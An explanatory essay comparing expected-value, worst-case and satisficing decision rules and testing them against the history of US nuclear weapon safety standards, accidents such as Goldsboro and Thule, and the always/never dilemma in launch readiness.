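# Do high-consequence safety institutions avoid worst cases or optimise expected outcomes?

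## How do the three decision rules differ, and how could one tell which an institution follows?

A few public bodies exist to prevent or prepare for events that are very unlikely in any given year but would do enormous harm. American weapons laboratories and military commands have to keep nuclear warheads from exploding by accident. British ministers and health officials have to decide how much vaccine and protective equipment to hold for a pandemic that may be decades away. The people who make these choices seldom see the event they are guarding against, so they learn little from experience about whether they have done too much or too little. They still have to decide how much protection is enough, since they could always add another lock to a warhead or fill another warehouse. Governments and AI companies now write safety rules for a similar kind of risk.

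Decision theory, the study of how people choose and ought to choose under uncertainty, has three rules that might describe when officials stop adding protection. Officials who follow expected-value maximisation weight the value of every outcome by its probability and take the option with the best total. Those who follow worst-case avoidance compare options only by the worst outcome each could lead to. Those who follow satisficing set a standard of safety and stop once they have met it. Officials may also follow no rule, in which case a country's level of protection is whatever its ministries, services and laboratories could agree on.

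### The rules

Safety bodies deal mostly in losses, so it is easiest to write the rules for losses. Let L(a, s) stand for the total loss, including the cost of protection, when an institution chooses option a and the world turns out to be in state s. Let p(s) be the probability of that state. Someone who maximises expected value then works as follows:

choose the a with the smallest Σ p(s) × L(a, s), adding over all states s

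If a safeguard makes the disaster less likely instead of less damaging, p also depends on a, and the sum works the same way. Stefánsson points out in *Catastrophic Risk* that this formula doesn't treat catastrophes specially. A terrible outcome counts only through its contribution to the sum, so any finite harm adds very little if its probability is small enough. If every death counts the same, a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths is exactly as bad as one certain death. Many people think the chance of a million deaths is worse, and a maximiser can agree only by counting each death as worse when many people die together.

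Worst-case avoidance drops the probabilities:

choose the a with the smallest max L(a, s), taking the largest loss over all states s

The mathematician Abraham Wald brought this rule into statistics around 1940. Wald (1949), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, proved that such solutions exist under fairly weak conditions. The rule is usually called maximin because, when outcomes are gains rather than losses, one maximises the minimum. Sniedovich, in *Wald's Mighty Maximin*, stresses that the decision-maker is assumed to have only a list of possible states and no view about which is likelier.

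Avoiding the worst case can mean giving up much better results in other scenarios. In one of Sniedovich's examples, the rule ranks an option that pays 3 in each of ten scenarios above an option that pays 2 in one scenario and between 100 and 900 in the other nine. In another, a decision-maker can protect a public facility against five possible disasters at five levels, costing 0, 1, 3, 6 or 12 million dollars. Only the 12 million project prevents all damage. Under the worst disaster, the combined cost of protection and damage is 16, 15, 14, 13 and 12 million respectively, so a decision-maker following the rule chooses the most expensive project, although every cheaper one does better in the other four scenarios. Sniedovich suggests treating the difference as an insurance premium.

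In the same table, the worst-case avoider's choice depends on which disasters are listed. If the worst of the five is removed, the avoider switches from the 12 million project to the 6 million one. Somebody has to decide which scenarios are plausible enough to list, which seems hard to do without some rough notion of probability. A strict worst-case avoider also sees no gain in a lock on a nuclear weapon that cuts the chance of an accidental explosion from one in a thousand to one in a million, because the explosion is still on the list.

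The statistician Leonard Savage proposed a variant in 1951, minimax regret. Regret is the shortfall from the best choice in hindsight:

R(a, s) = L(a, s) − the smallest loss that any option would have given in state s

and the rule is to choose the a whose largest regret is smallest. On Sniedovich's five projects this changes the answer completely. Full protection costs 12 million and the mildest disaster does no damage, so anyone who bought it could end up regretting the whole 12 million, more than with any other project. The projects at 1 and 3 million tie for the smallest maximum regret, at 3 million each. A set of teaching slides, TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010), recommends the rule to elected politicians, who may have to justify their decisions afterwards.

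Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), objected to the whole family. Simon, who worked on how organisations run as well as on economics, wrote that there was "a complete lack of evidence" that people facing complex choices perform such computations, or could. He proposed something cruder. The chooser sorts outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, then looks for an option whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory, and takes the first one that turns up. In a companion paper of 1956 he used the verb "satisfice" for this. In symbols, with k for the aspiration level (the standard the option has to meet) and D(a, s) for whatever the standard applies to:

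go through the options in order and take the first a for which D(a, s) ≤ k in every state s

In Simon's examples, a man selling a house decides that $15,000 is enough and accepts the first offer above it, and a chess player looks for a good move without asking whether it is the best. This approach can greatly reduce the effort of choosing. Simon tried his procedure on two middle-game chess positions in which the next sixteen moves could be played in about 10^24 ways, and he had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play in each.

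The order in which people search through options is part of this rule, and Simon admitted that in many settings nobody has a theory of what that order will be. The standard for a satisfactory option, which Simon called the aspiration level, can also change. In his account, it rises when people find satisfactory options easily and falls when they struggle, though they may instead keep the standard and widen the search. He thought more persistent people would search more and lower their standard less.

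### One choice, three answers

Suppose an institution can buy one of four levels of protection against a disaster that may strike in the coming year. The levels cost 0, 5, 20 and 80, and leave losses of 10,000, 4,000, 1,000 and 100 if the disaster comes.

| Level | Cost | Loss in the disaster | Total if it strikes | Expected total at 0.1% | Expected total at 1% | Expected total at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
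| 1 | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 5 | 4,000 | 4,005 | 9 | 45 | 405 |
| 3 | 20 | 1,000 | 1,020 | 21 | 30 | 120 |
| 4 | 80 | 100 | 180 | 80.1 | 81 | 90 |

If the probability of disaster is 1%, an expected-value maximiser buys level 3, which has an expected total of 30. A worst-case avoider buys level 4 because its total if disaster strikes, 180, is the lowest of any level. Minimax regret also selects level 4, since its largest possible regret is the 80 spent in a year without a disaster, whereas the largest for level 3 is 840. A satisficer who starts from the cheapest level and requires only that losses in the disaster stay below 5,000 rejects level 1 and buys level 2.

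The maximiser moves down to level 2 if the probability is 0.1% and up to level 4 if it is 10%. The other choosers' decisions don't change. The maximiser switches levels only at about 0.08%, 0.5% and 6.7%, so even a maximiser would buy level 3 at both 0.6% and 6%.

A single choice is therefore weak evidence of which rule an institution follows. A satisficer would choose Level 2, but so would a maximiser who puts the chance of disaster at 0.1%. A worst-case avoider would choose Level 4, but so would a maximiser who puts that chance at 10%. An analyst who can pick the probabilities afterwards can make almost any one decision look like maximising.

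### Why the probabilities are so often missing

The example assumes that somebody knows the probability. Researchers call it deep uncertainty when decision-makers do not know the probabilities of the outcomes or cannot agree on them. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2020) takes its definition from an encyclopedia of operations research. That definition covers cases where people can list the plausible outcomes but cannot rank them by likelihood, and cases where they know only that they do not know. *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022) distinguishes these cases more sharply, using "ambiguity" when the list of outcomes is complete and only the probabilities are missing, and "uncertainty" when nobody could write the complete list in advance.

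Rare catastrophes produce deep uncertainty because they leave almost no record. If the yearly chance of some disaster is 0.1%, a country has about a 93% chance of going 75 years without one. If the yearly chance is 1%, the probability is still about 47%. Seventy-five years without the disaster therefore favours the lower figure by only about two to one, and in the example those two figures call for different levels of protection. The record is strong evidence against a yearly chance of 10%, which would give it a probability of less than one in 2,000. These calculations depend on the risk staying the same for 75 years, but weapons, travel and laboratories have changed in that time.

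A catastrophe can be very rare and still have a well-founded probability. Stefánsson's example is an asteroid striking the earth, whose likelihood people can calculate with good confidence. He contrasts it with geo-engineering and artificial intelligence, for which precise probabilities are missing. An accidental nuclear explosion probably falls in between, since engineers can test a component many thousands of times but cannot do the same with a crew's behaviour in a crisis.

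Expected-value reasoning can also sometimes work under deep uncertainty. Experts who disagree about whether the chance is 1% or 5% can still agree on level 3. Expected value fails to settle the choice when their estimates fall on opposite sides of a switching point, as 0.1% and 1% do.

Some analysts have developed methods for people who are stuck in this way. Mogensen and Thorstad describe a study of climate policy by Robalino and Lempert, who ran three policies (a carbon tax, a technology subsidy, and both together) through a computer model. They used 1,611 combinations of assumptions to represent an unmanageable range of possible futures, and looked for a policy with low regret across the scenarios they built from these. As far as Mogensen and Thorstad could find, the method's developers do not specify how low regret must be, and users presumably set their own threshold. Schwartz, Ben-Haim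 and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, call the general approach robust satisficing, which means deciding what outcome would be good enough and then choosing the option that delivers it under the widest set of circumstances.

### What institutions do and what they should do

Schwartz and colleagues recommend a way of deciding, while Simon mainly described how people decide, though he thought his model might also serve as advice. Descriptions and recommendations use the same terms, so they are easy to confuse. An institution may satisfice when it ought to maximise, or maximise using made-up numbers when it ought to satisfice, so finding that weapon designers settled for a fixed standard would not show that they were right to do so.

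Supporters of the different rules agree more than their rivalry suggests about what people should do. Artinger and colleagues, who are sympathetic to satisficing, accept that it is typically inferior to optimising when the probabilities are known, but argue that it can do better when nobody can work out the best action. The developers of robust methods also agree that expected value is the right guide when risks are well defined. Worst-case avoidance has fewer supporters as a general rule, and its defenders usually confine it to special conditions. Mogensen and Thorstad distinguish the standard that makes a choice right from the procedure people use to reach it. A health department could hold that the right stockpile is the one with the best expected value, and still tell its staff to fill the warehouse to a fixed line because that is the most reliable way to get close to it.

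The descriptive question can also mean either which rule predicts an institution's decisions or which rule it actually uses. Artinger and colleagues contrast Simon, who wanted to know how people actually decided, with the economist Milton Friedman. Friedman thought a theory of choice needed only to predict what people do, as if they were maximising, whether or not anyone did the sums. One can often study large public bodies both ways, because officials write memoranda. A document that compares the price of a safeguard with the losses it would prevent gives evidence of how officials decided, which a list of final decisions cannot provide.

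### Telling them apart

The four-level example suggests that the most direct test is whether an institution's conduct changes when the probability changes. If scientists report that a pandemic has become ten times likelier and nobody alters the plans, that counts against expected-value maximisation, provided the change was big enough to cross a switching point. Real institutions can usually buy slightly more or less protection, so an expected-value maximiser should make some adjustment. A worst-case avoider should react only when a scenario is added to its list or removed from it. A satisficer is harder to identify, because its standard may itself be a probability. Suppose the yearly chance of losing more than 5,000 must not exceed one in a thousand. At a probability of 1% the satisficer needs level 2, but at one in two thousand it needs no protection. Such a satisficer responds to a change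 in probability only when it crosses the one-in-a-thousand threshold.

Another sign is whether officials compare the costs and benefits of each additional step of protection. Going from level 3 to level 4 costs 60 and saves 900 if the disaster happens. The disaster has a 1% chance, so the expected saving is 9 and the maximiser declines. The worst-case avoider compares the cost with the full 900, as though the disaster were certain, and accepts. The satisficer has no reason to make the comparison.

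The three therefore stop at different levels. The satisficer stops at level 2 even though, at 1%, spending another 15 would save an expected 30. Refusing a cheap improvement because the design already passes is about the clearest sign of satisficing. The worst-case avoider continues long after the maximiser has stopped. If a fifth level cost 170 and removed all losses, the worst-case avoider would take it, paying 90 more than for level 4 to save 100 in a disaster with a 1% chance of happening. In practice a budget would often stop the spending first, and one would then have to ask who set the budget and how.

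The last sign, and probably the most revealing, is what makes an institution change its standard. A maximiser revises it when estimates of probability, damage or cost change. If Simon is right about satisficers, their standard should gradually rise when it is easy to meet and fall when it is hard, whether or not the risk has changed. They should also do little while they meet the standard and start searching in earnest for alternatives just after they miss it. Accidents make the two rules harder to tell apart, because a near miss is both a failure to meet the standard and a good reason to raise the estimated probability of an accident. One can distinguish them by checking whether anybody made a new estimate.

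All of this assumes that an institution follows a rule. Its conduct may instead result from bargaining among organisations with their own interests. Suppose a military service pays for protection out of its own budget and will not spend more than 25, while a safety office, which would be blamed for a disaster, rejects any level that leaves losses over 2,000. Only level 3 satisfies both. The maximiser makes the same choice at a probability of 1%, but neither organisation has mentioned a probability.

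For group decisions, Simon's paper replaces the single payoff with a list of payoffs, one for each member, and counts an option as satisfactory if it gives every member at least a set minimum. Simon called the result a viable solution. Bargaining can therefore look like satisficing from outside, but the standard belongs to the parties rather than the institution, and it is possible that nobody chose the overall level of safety.

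Bargaining, however, predicts different changes. If the probability of disaster doubles, the bargain should hold unless the news gives one party more power. If the cost of protection moves from the service's budget to the treasury's, the service no longer has a reason to object to level 4, even though the costs and losses to the country are unchanged. A new minister, a transfer of responsibility or a public scandal should affect the decision more than a new risk assessment. The weakness of the hypothesis is that an ingenious historian can find an interest behind any decision after it is made. It is useful only where one can say beforehand what each party wanted, and then check whether the outcome changed when their power changed.

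## How did nuclear weapon designers decide what counts as safe enough?

Since 1968, American designers have worked to numerical limits on the chance that a nuclear weapon explodes by accident. These limits look very much like aspiration levels, because a weapon passes if its estimated chance is below them. But they came from guesses about what the public would tolerate, and engineers soon concluded that they could not measure whether a weapon met them. More than twenty years later, most of the stockpile still did not meet them.

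Designers of the first bombs had little need for such a figure because crews kept the nuclear core apart from the rest of the weapon until shortly before use. A crash could set off the ordinary explosives but not cause a nuclear explosion. In *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, Weaver, an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, counts five accidents in 1950 and more than 30 accidents and lesser incidents over the next ten years. Sandia designs the electrical and safety systems of American warheads. In the late 1950s designers moved to sealed weapons with the nuclear material already inside. These were quicker to use and needed less maintenance, but only switches and similar components kept the energy that could set off the material from reaching it.

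### A limit borrowed from natural disasters

In the 1950s, analysts on an Army study used fifty years of American disasters to judge how much risk was acceptable. According to Weaver, they assumed that the public would accept accidental nuclear explosions about as often as it suffered major natural disasters such as earthquakes. They recommended a maximum chance of such an explosion of one in 100,000 a year for hydrogen bombs and one in 125 a year for less powerful atomic bombs. Weaver takes these figures from *Command and Control*, a history by journalist Eric Schlosser.

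The assumption is weak. People live with earthquakes because nobody can stop them, but a government chooses how many bombs to build and where to fly them. Deriving a limit this way also leaves out the cost of making weapons safer, which an expected-value maximiser would have to know.

The gap between the two limits resembles expected-value reasoning, but a stricter limit for the bigger bomb doesn't require it. The limit for hydrogen bombs is 800 times stricter, which would give both kinds of bomb the same expected loss if a hydrogen bomb did 800 times as much harm. Large natural disasters are also much rarer than small ones, so limits based on the historical record would be stricter for the bigger bomb without anyone multiplying a probability by a loss.

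Designers work on one weapon at a time, so they need a limit for each weapon rather than for the country. The conversion is simple:

limit per weapon = accepted explosions per year × years in the stockpile ÷ number of weapons

If the country accepts 0.00001 explosions a year, and 1,000 weapons each spend 10 years in the stockpile, each weapon's chance of exploding during its life can be at most one in ten million. With 10,000 weapons, the limit would be one in 100 million. In October 1957 the Armed Forces Special Weapons Project, a joint military organisation for nuclear weapons, reported on acceptable probabilities of explosion for individual weapons. According to Weaver, its figure for a weapon that stays in storage was one in ten million over the weapon's lifetime.

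The same study had much higher figures for weapons loaded onto aircraft. Weaver reports a one-in-five chance per decade that a hydrogen bomb would go off, and a 100% chance for an atomic bomb. One in five per decade is about 2% a year, some 2,000 times the Army's limit. His summary doesn't make clear whether the analysts accepted these risks or merely expected them. If they accepted them, they had relaxed the standard to suit how the military wanted to operate, much as Simon predicted satisficers would when a standard is hard to meet. Otherwise, they were describing a practice whose risks far exceeded the Army's limit.

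### Goldsboro

On 24 January 1961 the right wing of a B-52 bomber failed over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two nuclear weapons fell out as the aircraft broke up. One smashed on impact, and the other came down by parachute with little damage. Parker Jones, a Sandia engineer who reviewed the accident in 1969, noted that the second bomb had four safety mechanisms and that the break-up and fall had damaged or activated three. The fourth was a low-voltage switch set to "safe". Jones pointed out that short circuits and human error had turned such switches on during other flights.

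Designers had relied partly on sensors that detected acceleration or air pressure, assuming that only a bomb on its way to a target would experience the right conditions. But as Donnell (2011) points out in *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety*, a bomb goes through essentially the same conditions whether a crew drops it deliberately or it falls out of a disintegrating aircraft.

After accidents in this period, military spokesmen told the public that an accidental nuclear explosion was "essentially impossible". Weaver thinks this confidence held back safety work, because no weapon had ever exploded by accident and people could argue that existing practice was working. Goldsboro shows that this record was weak evidence of safety, since the bomb did not explode but anyone who looked at how it had survived had good reason to raise their estimate of the risk.

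### The Walske criteria

By the late 1960s, government agencies were stating weapon safety in ways that nobody could compare. According to Weaver, some assumed that an accident had happened, while others included the chance of the accident in the calculation. It was often unclear whether a probability covered one weapon or all of them, and whether it covered a year or a lifetime. In March and April 1968 Carl Walske, who chaired the Defense Department's liaison committee with the civilian Atomic Energy Commission, set the limits that designers still use. The first three rows below show those limits, which a congressional panel reprinted in the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990). The last two rows come from the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014).

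| Situation | Highest permitted chance of a premature nuclear explosion | Counted per |
|---|---|---|
| Normal environments, before launch or pre-arming | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | weapon lifetime |
| Abnormal environments, before launch or pre-arming | 1 in 1,000,000 | accident or exposure |
| High explosive detonates at any one point (counting only yields above 4 pounds of TNT) | 1 in 1,000,000 | detonation of this kind |
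| Missile warhead after launch, before the final arming signal | 1 in 10,000 | not specified |
| Bomb after the pre-arm signal, where an explosion would endanger the aircraft | 1 in 1,000 | not specified |

Normal environments are the conditions planners expect in storage, transport and service, and a weapon must still work fully after exposure to them. In an abnormal environment, such as a fire or a crash, the weapon may stop working but must remain safe.

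The third row is the one-point safety rule. In most warheads, a shell of high explosive surrounds the nuclear material and compresses it when the explosive detonates. A crash or fire would probably set off the explosive at a single point. Walske required that the nuclear yield in that case almost certainly stay below the equivalent of four pounds of TNT, and that this follow from the nuclear design itself rather than from an added safety device.

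The limits are much looser after launch or pre-arming. By then somebody has deliberately set the weapon on its way to a target, and a safety device that blocks it would stop it from working as intended. An expected-value maximiser would relax the limits for that reason, but so would most people without calculating anything, and the round powers of ten don't look like the result of a calculation.

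The one-in-a-million limit for abnormal environments applies only after something has gone wrong. The total risk is

chance of an explosion = chance of an accident × chance of an explosion if there is an accident

and Walske limited only the last term. Donnell counts 32 American accidents in which high explosive burned or detonated or radioactive material escaped, none of which caused even a partial nuclear explosion. Suppose that each had involved five weapons that exactly met the limit. The chance of at least one nuclear explosion would have been about one in 6,000. With ten times as many accidents it would have been about one in 600, and every weapon would still have passed.

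Assuming the accident, which Weaver describes as the conservative approach, is a reasonable way to judge designers, who control the warhead but not how often bombers fly. But it leaves out how likely accidents are, which is a large part of the risk. When the United States ended airborne alert flights after a bomber crashed at Thule, Greenland, in 1968, it made an accidental explosion less likely without bringing any weapon closer to the standard. Somebody maximising expected value would want to weigh the expense of better warheads against the drawbacks of fewer flights, and Walske's limit doesn't help with that. His limits also stay the same as the stockpile grows, whereas the per-weapon figure in the 1950s arithmetic becomes stricter.

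### A limit that nobody could measure

Sandia created a safety organisation for weapon design in the same year (Stevens 2001, *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*). Its engineers soon decided that they could not work out whether a weapon met Walske's limits, because too few weapons had been through accidents. Thirty-two accidents without a nuclear explosion show, with 95% confidence, only that the chance of one is below about 9% per accident. Showing with the same confidence that the chance is below one in a million would take about three million such accidents. Donnell adds that no number of destructive tests would be enough, given the uncertainty about what real accidents might involve.

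But the engineers could find out how components behaved when damaged. Earlier designers had assumed that soldered joints would come apart and that a short circuit to ground would turn the weapon into a dud. Tests showed that circuit boards could melt and make new connections, that wires from opposite sides of a warhead could touch, and that an impact or a stray signal could force switches closed. Sandia's staff filled a "burned board room" with the results and showed it to their managers and visiting defence officials.

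They then changed the question. Instead of estimating how likely each accident was, they looked for a design that would stay safe in accidents nobody had thought of. They called the result Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety, and it rests on three principles:

- **Isolation:** barriers keep electrical and other energy away from the parts that a nuclear explosion requires.
- **Incompatibility:** the switches in those barriers, called strong links, open only to signals that an accident is very unlikely to imitate.
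- **Inoperability:** some part that the weapon needs in order to explode, called a weak link, fails permanently before the barriers do.

Suppose burning jet fuel surrounds a bomb. The heat may send current through damaged wiring, but the barriers block it. A strong link that needs a coded pattern continues to block the current because stray current will almost certainly not reproduce the pattern. The weapon does not store the pattern until the crew arms it. If the fire lasts long enough, the barriers may melt, but the weak link contains a material that melts at a much lower temperature, so by then the bomb can no longer work.

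Using independent strong links also made the safety limit easier to test. The House Armed Services Committee panel reported that tests and analysis gave confidence that one strong link would fail less than once in a thousand exposures, so two independent links could meet the one-in-a-million limit. About 3,000 successful tests can support a one-in-a-thousand claim for a single link, whereas supporting a one-in-a-million claim for the whole weapon would take about three million. But multiplying the two links' failure rates is valid only if the links fail independently. If one in every hundred failures of the first link also disabled the second through a shared cause, the chance of losing both would be about one in 100,000, ten times the limit. Weaver warns that true independence becomes harder to achieve as designs become more complex.

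This approach involves a good deal of worst-case reasoning. Donnell defines assured safety as a design that is safe "regardless of the accident scenario", including scenarios that the designers never considered. He also advises engineers to assume that fire, crushing, shock and stray electricity may occur together, or one after another in the worst possible order. Neither step requires judging which accidents are likely. But Sandia's engineers did not follow worst-case avoidance strictly, because they accepted a small chance of failure and took it as given that the weapon must work when properly ordered. Their method is closer to the robust satisficing that Schwartz and colleagues recommend.

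### The weapons that did not pass

In 1990 a panel chaired by the physicist Sidney Drell reviewed the stockpile for the House Armed Services Committee and found that most weapons would need modification to meet modern safety criteria, unless the government retired them. Thirteen years after the first bomb with Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety entered service, only 52% of weapons had it. Only 25% had insensitive high explosive, which takes an impact of roughly 1,200 miles an hour to set off, compared with about 100 for conventional high explosive. Designers had also used faster computers to model explosions in three dimensions, and had discovered that some warheads were more likely to explode by accident than they had believed.

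An earlier presidential task group found that in 1973 engineers identified technical ways to improve the stockpile, but that nobody began modifying weapons until 1984. It called this delay "distressing". The worst example was the SRAM-A, a short-range missile that strategic bombers carried on alert. From 1974 people repeatedly raised concerns that a fire or a collision on the ground could scatter plutonium or even cause a nuclear explosion, but the missile stayed on alert until June 1990.

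It is hard to believe that officials were balancing expected losses against costs when they delayed modifying the old weapons, because they had such poor information about the losses. For some weapons, nobody had the data for a credible safety analysis. The panel also found no technical reason to delay. A maximiser could argue that it makes little sense to pay for an expensive modification to a weapon that is about to retire, and many of the old weapons were waiting for retirement. Weaver says that both the military and the laboratories were reluctant to undertake such drastic and costly work.

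Satisficing doesn't explain the delay well either. Simon's satisficer should search hardest just after failing to meet a standard, but much of the stockpile failed to meet this one for two decades. In practice the limits governed new designs, while older weapons stayed in service without meeting them.

Bargaining seems a better explanation. The programme for improving old weapons had given priority to building new ones. The service that would use a weapon always chaired the groups reviewing its safety, and most of their members reported to that service, so objecting could damage a member's career. The SRAM-A was removed from the Air Force's bombers only after the public learned of the problem, though the new computer models appeared in the same few years, so publicity may not have been the only cause. The panel also praised the government for quickly correcting a fault in nuclear artillery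 shells, so the services did not resist every improvement.

For the Navy's Trident II missile, officials did weigh the added safety of insensitive explosive against the missile's performance. Insensitive explosive has about two-thirds the energy of conventional explosive per pound, so a warhead needs more of it. In 1983 the designers could have used it by carrying seven warheads instead of eight, giving up perhaps 10% of the missile's range, or making each warhead somewhat less powerful. They kept the conventional explosive because they judged the safety gain almost insignificant, given that the Navy handles its missiles in isolated places.

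This resembles the step-by-step comparison that a maximiser makes. But the designers had numbers for the military drawbacks and only a judgement of the benefit. Seven years later, the panel was still asking for a reasonable estimate of the chance that a loading accident would detonate the missile's propellant, and of the chance that the detonation would set off the warhead.

Drell's panel had no formula of its own. Its members wrote that there was "no clear answer" to how safe is safe enough, and that there was "nothing magic" about one in a million. They thought it physically impossible to confirm such figures for every contingency. They wanted designers to do better where practical, and thought one sign that designers had gone far enough was that even a major commitment of money and a significant military sacrifice would bring only marginal gains. Meeting that test would require designers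 to go beyond the first acceptable design.

### A standard that has hardly moved

The Department of Energy's order *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program*, approved on 5 August 2026, retains all three of Walske's limits. ("Surety" is the official term for safety, security and control together.) In the 58 years since he set them, the Cold War has ended, the stockpile has shrunk and computer models have improved greatly. These changes would have given an expected-value maximiser several reasons to revise the figures. Simon's account does not fit well either, since he expected a standard to rise once people found it easy to meet. By 2012, according to Weaver, specialists at a workshop on the subject were not greatly worried about the safety of existing warheads.

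By 1990 the Department of Energy had also added a safety requirement to prevent plutonium from being scattered, though without a numerical standard. Its current order requires two independent safeguards against every credible sequence of events that could lead to a nuclear explosion while staff are working on a weapon. An official may approve the work once these are in place, but the department describes them as a minimum and tells staff to look for more, to make an explosion as unlikely as reasonably practical. This is not quite satisficing as Simon described it, because staff are supposed to keep searching after they meet the standard.

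Weaver reports that planners shelved more substantial safety improvements to the B61-12 bomb because of their cost and the time they would take. He also describes a general reluctance to spend billions on weapons that already appear to meet their requirements. This looks like satisficing, or stopping once a design is good enough, but the improvements were expensive, so planners trying to maximise expected outcomes might also have rejected them.

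The Defense Department has long tied its safety goal to military needs. Its 1984 policy called for "maximum safety consistent with operational requirements". *DoD Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2013) also required "maximum nuclear weapons surety, consistent with operational requirements". Its replacement, *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024), has nearly the same phrase without the word "maximum".

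The omission of "maximum" from the sentence in the 2024 edition is weak evidence of a change in policy. That edition still requires designers to use advanced safety technology "to the maximum extent practical", and the older manual, which has "maximum" in the corresponding sentence, stays in force until the Department of Defense replaces it. In the department's announcement of the new edition, *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards*, an official said that the four general standards behind the programme had not changed in substance since 1960.

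Under a literal reading of the older wording, officials should settle the military requirements first and then get as much safety as those requirements allow. This is one answer to the always/never dilemma, which is that a weapon must always work when properly ordered and never otherwise. It does not maximise expected value, because it sets no rate for trading a little military performance for a large gain in safety. How safe the weapon is then depends heavily on who writes the military requirements and how willing they are to relax them.

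## What happened when nuclear safety conflicted with readiness to launch?

Commanders face the always/never dilemma more directly than weapon designers do, because they rely on the same crews, aircraft and radio links both to launch at any moment and never to launch by mistake. Feaver named the dilemma in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992). The political scientist Scott Sagan took up the phrase in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), in a passage that Milan reproduces in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*. Sagan writes that American leaders wanted forces that could strike an enormous variety of targets at any hour, even after a catastrophic attack, but also wanted no serious accident, no accidental detonation and no unauthorised use. In his view, they were asking the military "to do the impossible".

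The "always" requirement comes from deterrence. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes the usual view that a threat to retaliate is credible only if retaliation is certain, even after a surprise attack. Commanders therefore face two worst cases. One is a nuclear war started by accident, mistake or an unauthorised order. The other is an attack by an enemy who believes, perhaps correctly, that the United States could not strike back.

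Worst-case avoidance can't guide policy until somebody decides whether accidental war or failure to retaliate is worse. If accidental war is worse, the rule favours every lock and delay, up to storing the warheads apart from the missiles. If failure to retaliate is worse, it favours removing anything that could slow a launch. But either policy could end in a full-scale nuclear war, with about equal losses, in which case the rule provides little basis for choosing between them. The policies then differ mainly in how likely they make that war, and worst-case avoidance ignores likelihood.

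Suppose each officer in a launch crew carries out 99% of valid orders and acts on one false order in a thousand. If two officers must agree, and they err independently, the crew carries out 98% of valid orders and one in a million false ones. Adding a third officer changes those figures to 97% and one in a billion. Someone maximising expected value would ask how much the lost percentage point weakens deterrence and how often false orders are likely to arrive. A satisficer would set a minimum standard for each figure and stop adding officers once the crew met both.

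### Bombers in the air

General Thomas Power led Strategic Air Command, the part of the Air Force that ran its nuclear bombers and missiles. In 1958 he began keeping armed bombers in the air, so that some could retaliate even if a Soviet attack destroyed the rest on their runways. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Perils of Chrome Dome* (2011), up to 12 were normally in the air at once on 24-hour missions, and the command flew as many as 75 such missions a day during the Cuban missile crisis. Power treated losing the ability to retaliate as a worse danger than an accident with an armed bomber.

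The magazine links the programme to five B-52 crashes between January 1961 and January 1968, about one every 17 months. The first was at Goldsboro, within a week of Power publicly announcing that some bombers would always be airborne. In response, the Air Force strengthened the B-52's structure and continued the flights.

In January 1966 a bomber collided with its refuelling tanker over Palomares in Spain and released four nuclear weapons. Plutonium escaped onto farmland, more than 1,600 Air Force personnel took part in the clean-up, and the Navy needed 11 weeks to recover the bomb that fell into the sea. The flights continued. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the number of bombers aloft had already been cut to four because the country had more missiles and better warning of an attack. Other accounts date the cut after the crash, which would make the accident a likelier cause. Senior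 officials were at least discussing the programme before the crash, since a Joint Chiefs of Staff file (1965) includes a memorandum about it that their chairman sent to the Secretary of Defense five weeks earlier.

The flight that ended the programme was partly a safety measure. A B-52 circled above Thule in Greenland, where a radar scanned for Soviet missiles. *How a B-52 Crash in Greenland Became One of the Cold War's Worst Nuclear Accidents* (2026) explains that the crew could tell Washington whether a technical fault or a war was the cause if contact with the base was lost. On 21 January 1968 seat cushions near a heat source caught fire, the crew bailed out, and the bomber crashed on the sea ice and scattered plutonium from its four bombs.

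The next day the military took the nuclear weapons off its airborne alert aircraft. Kristensen (2004), in *The Airborne Alert Program Over Greenland*, names both the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command as the source of the order. The Department of Defense later said the alert ended because of its rising cost, the accidents at Palomares and Thule, and the arrival of missiles that could survive an attack and respond quickly. Reese repeats these reasons in *DoD nuclear mishaps*. An expected-value maximiser would weigh the same considerations, though neither text gives a probability of another crash.

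The timing fits that account less well. Neither the cost of the flights nor the missile force had suddenly changed, and a fifth crash in seven years should not have greatly altered estimates of how often bombers crash. But Denmark, which governed Greenland, banned nuclear weapons from its territory and was less than 48 hours from an election. The National Security Archive's *Greenland "Green Light"* reports that an earlier Danish prime minister had secretly acquiesced in American nuclear deployments, and the crash exposed the contradiction between this and the ban. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* describes four months of negotiations that ended in a new agreement between Denmark and the United States.

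The Palomares accident had also embarrassed Washington abroad, but the flights continued. Most likely, missiles had made the airborne alert dispensable, and the crash at Thule determined when it ended. Kristensen reports that Strategic Air Command still had a Thule monitoring mission in 1969, flown without nuclear weapons and outside Greenland's airspace, so monitoring the radar had apparently never required carrying them.

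### Locks on the weapons

By 1960 the United States had placed many nuclear weapons in Europe, some of them on aircraft that allied pilots would fly. Members of Congress who toured the bases that year found armed allied aircraft on alert with little more than an American sentry to stop an unauthorised take-off. For the weapons assigned to NATO forces, President Kennedy put the danger of unauthorised use ahead of readiness to launch. In June 1962 he ordered permissive action links for them, which are coded locks that someone must open before a weapon can work.

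Military officers objected that a lost code, a broken radio or a faulty lock could leave them with a useless weapon during a war. Kennedy's order did not cover Strategic Air Command's long-range bombers and missiles or the Navy's missile submarines, and both organisations resisted similar controls. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman missile launch officer, later wrote that Strategic Air Command kept the unlocking code in its silos at eight zeros until 1977 so that the code could never delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this.

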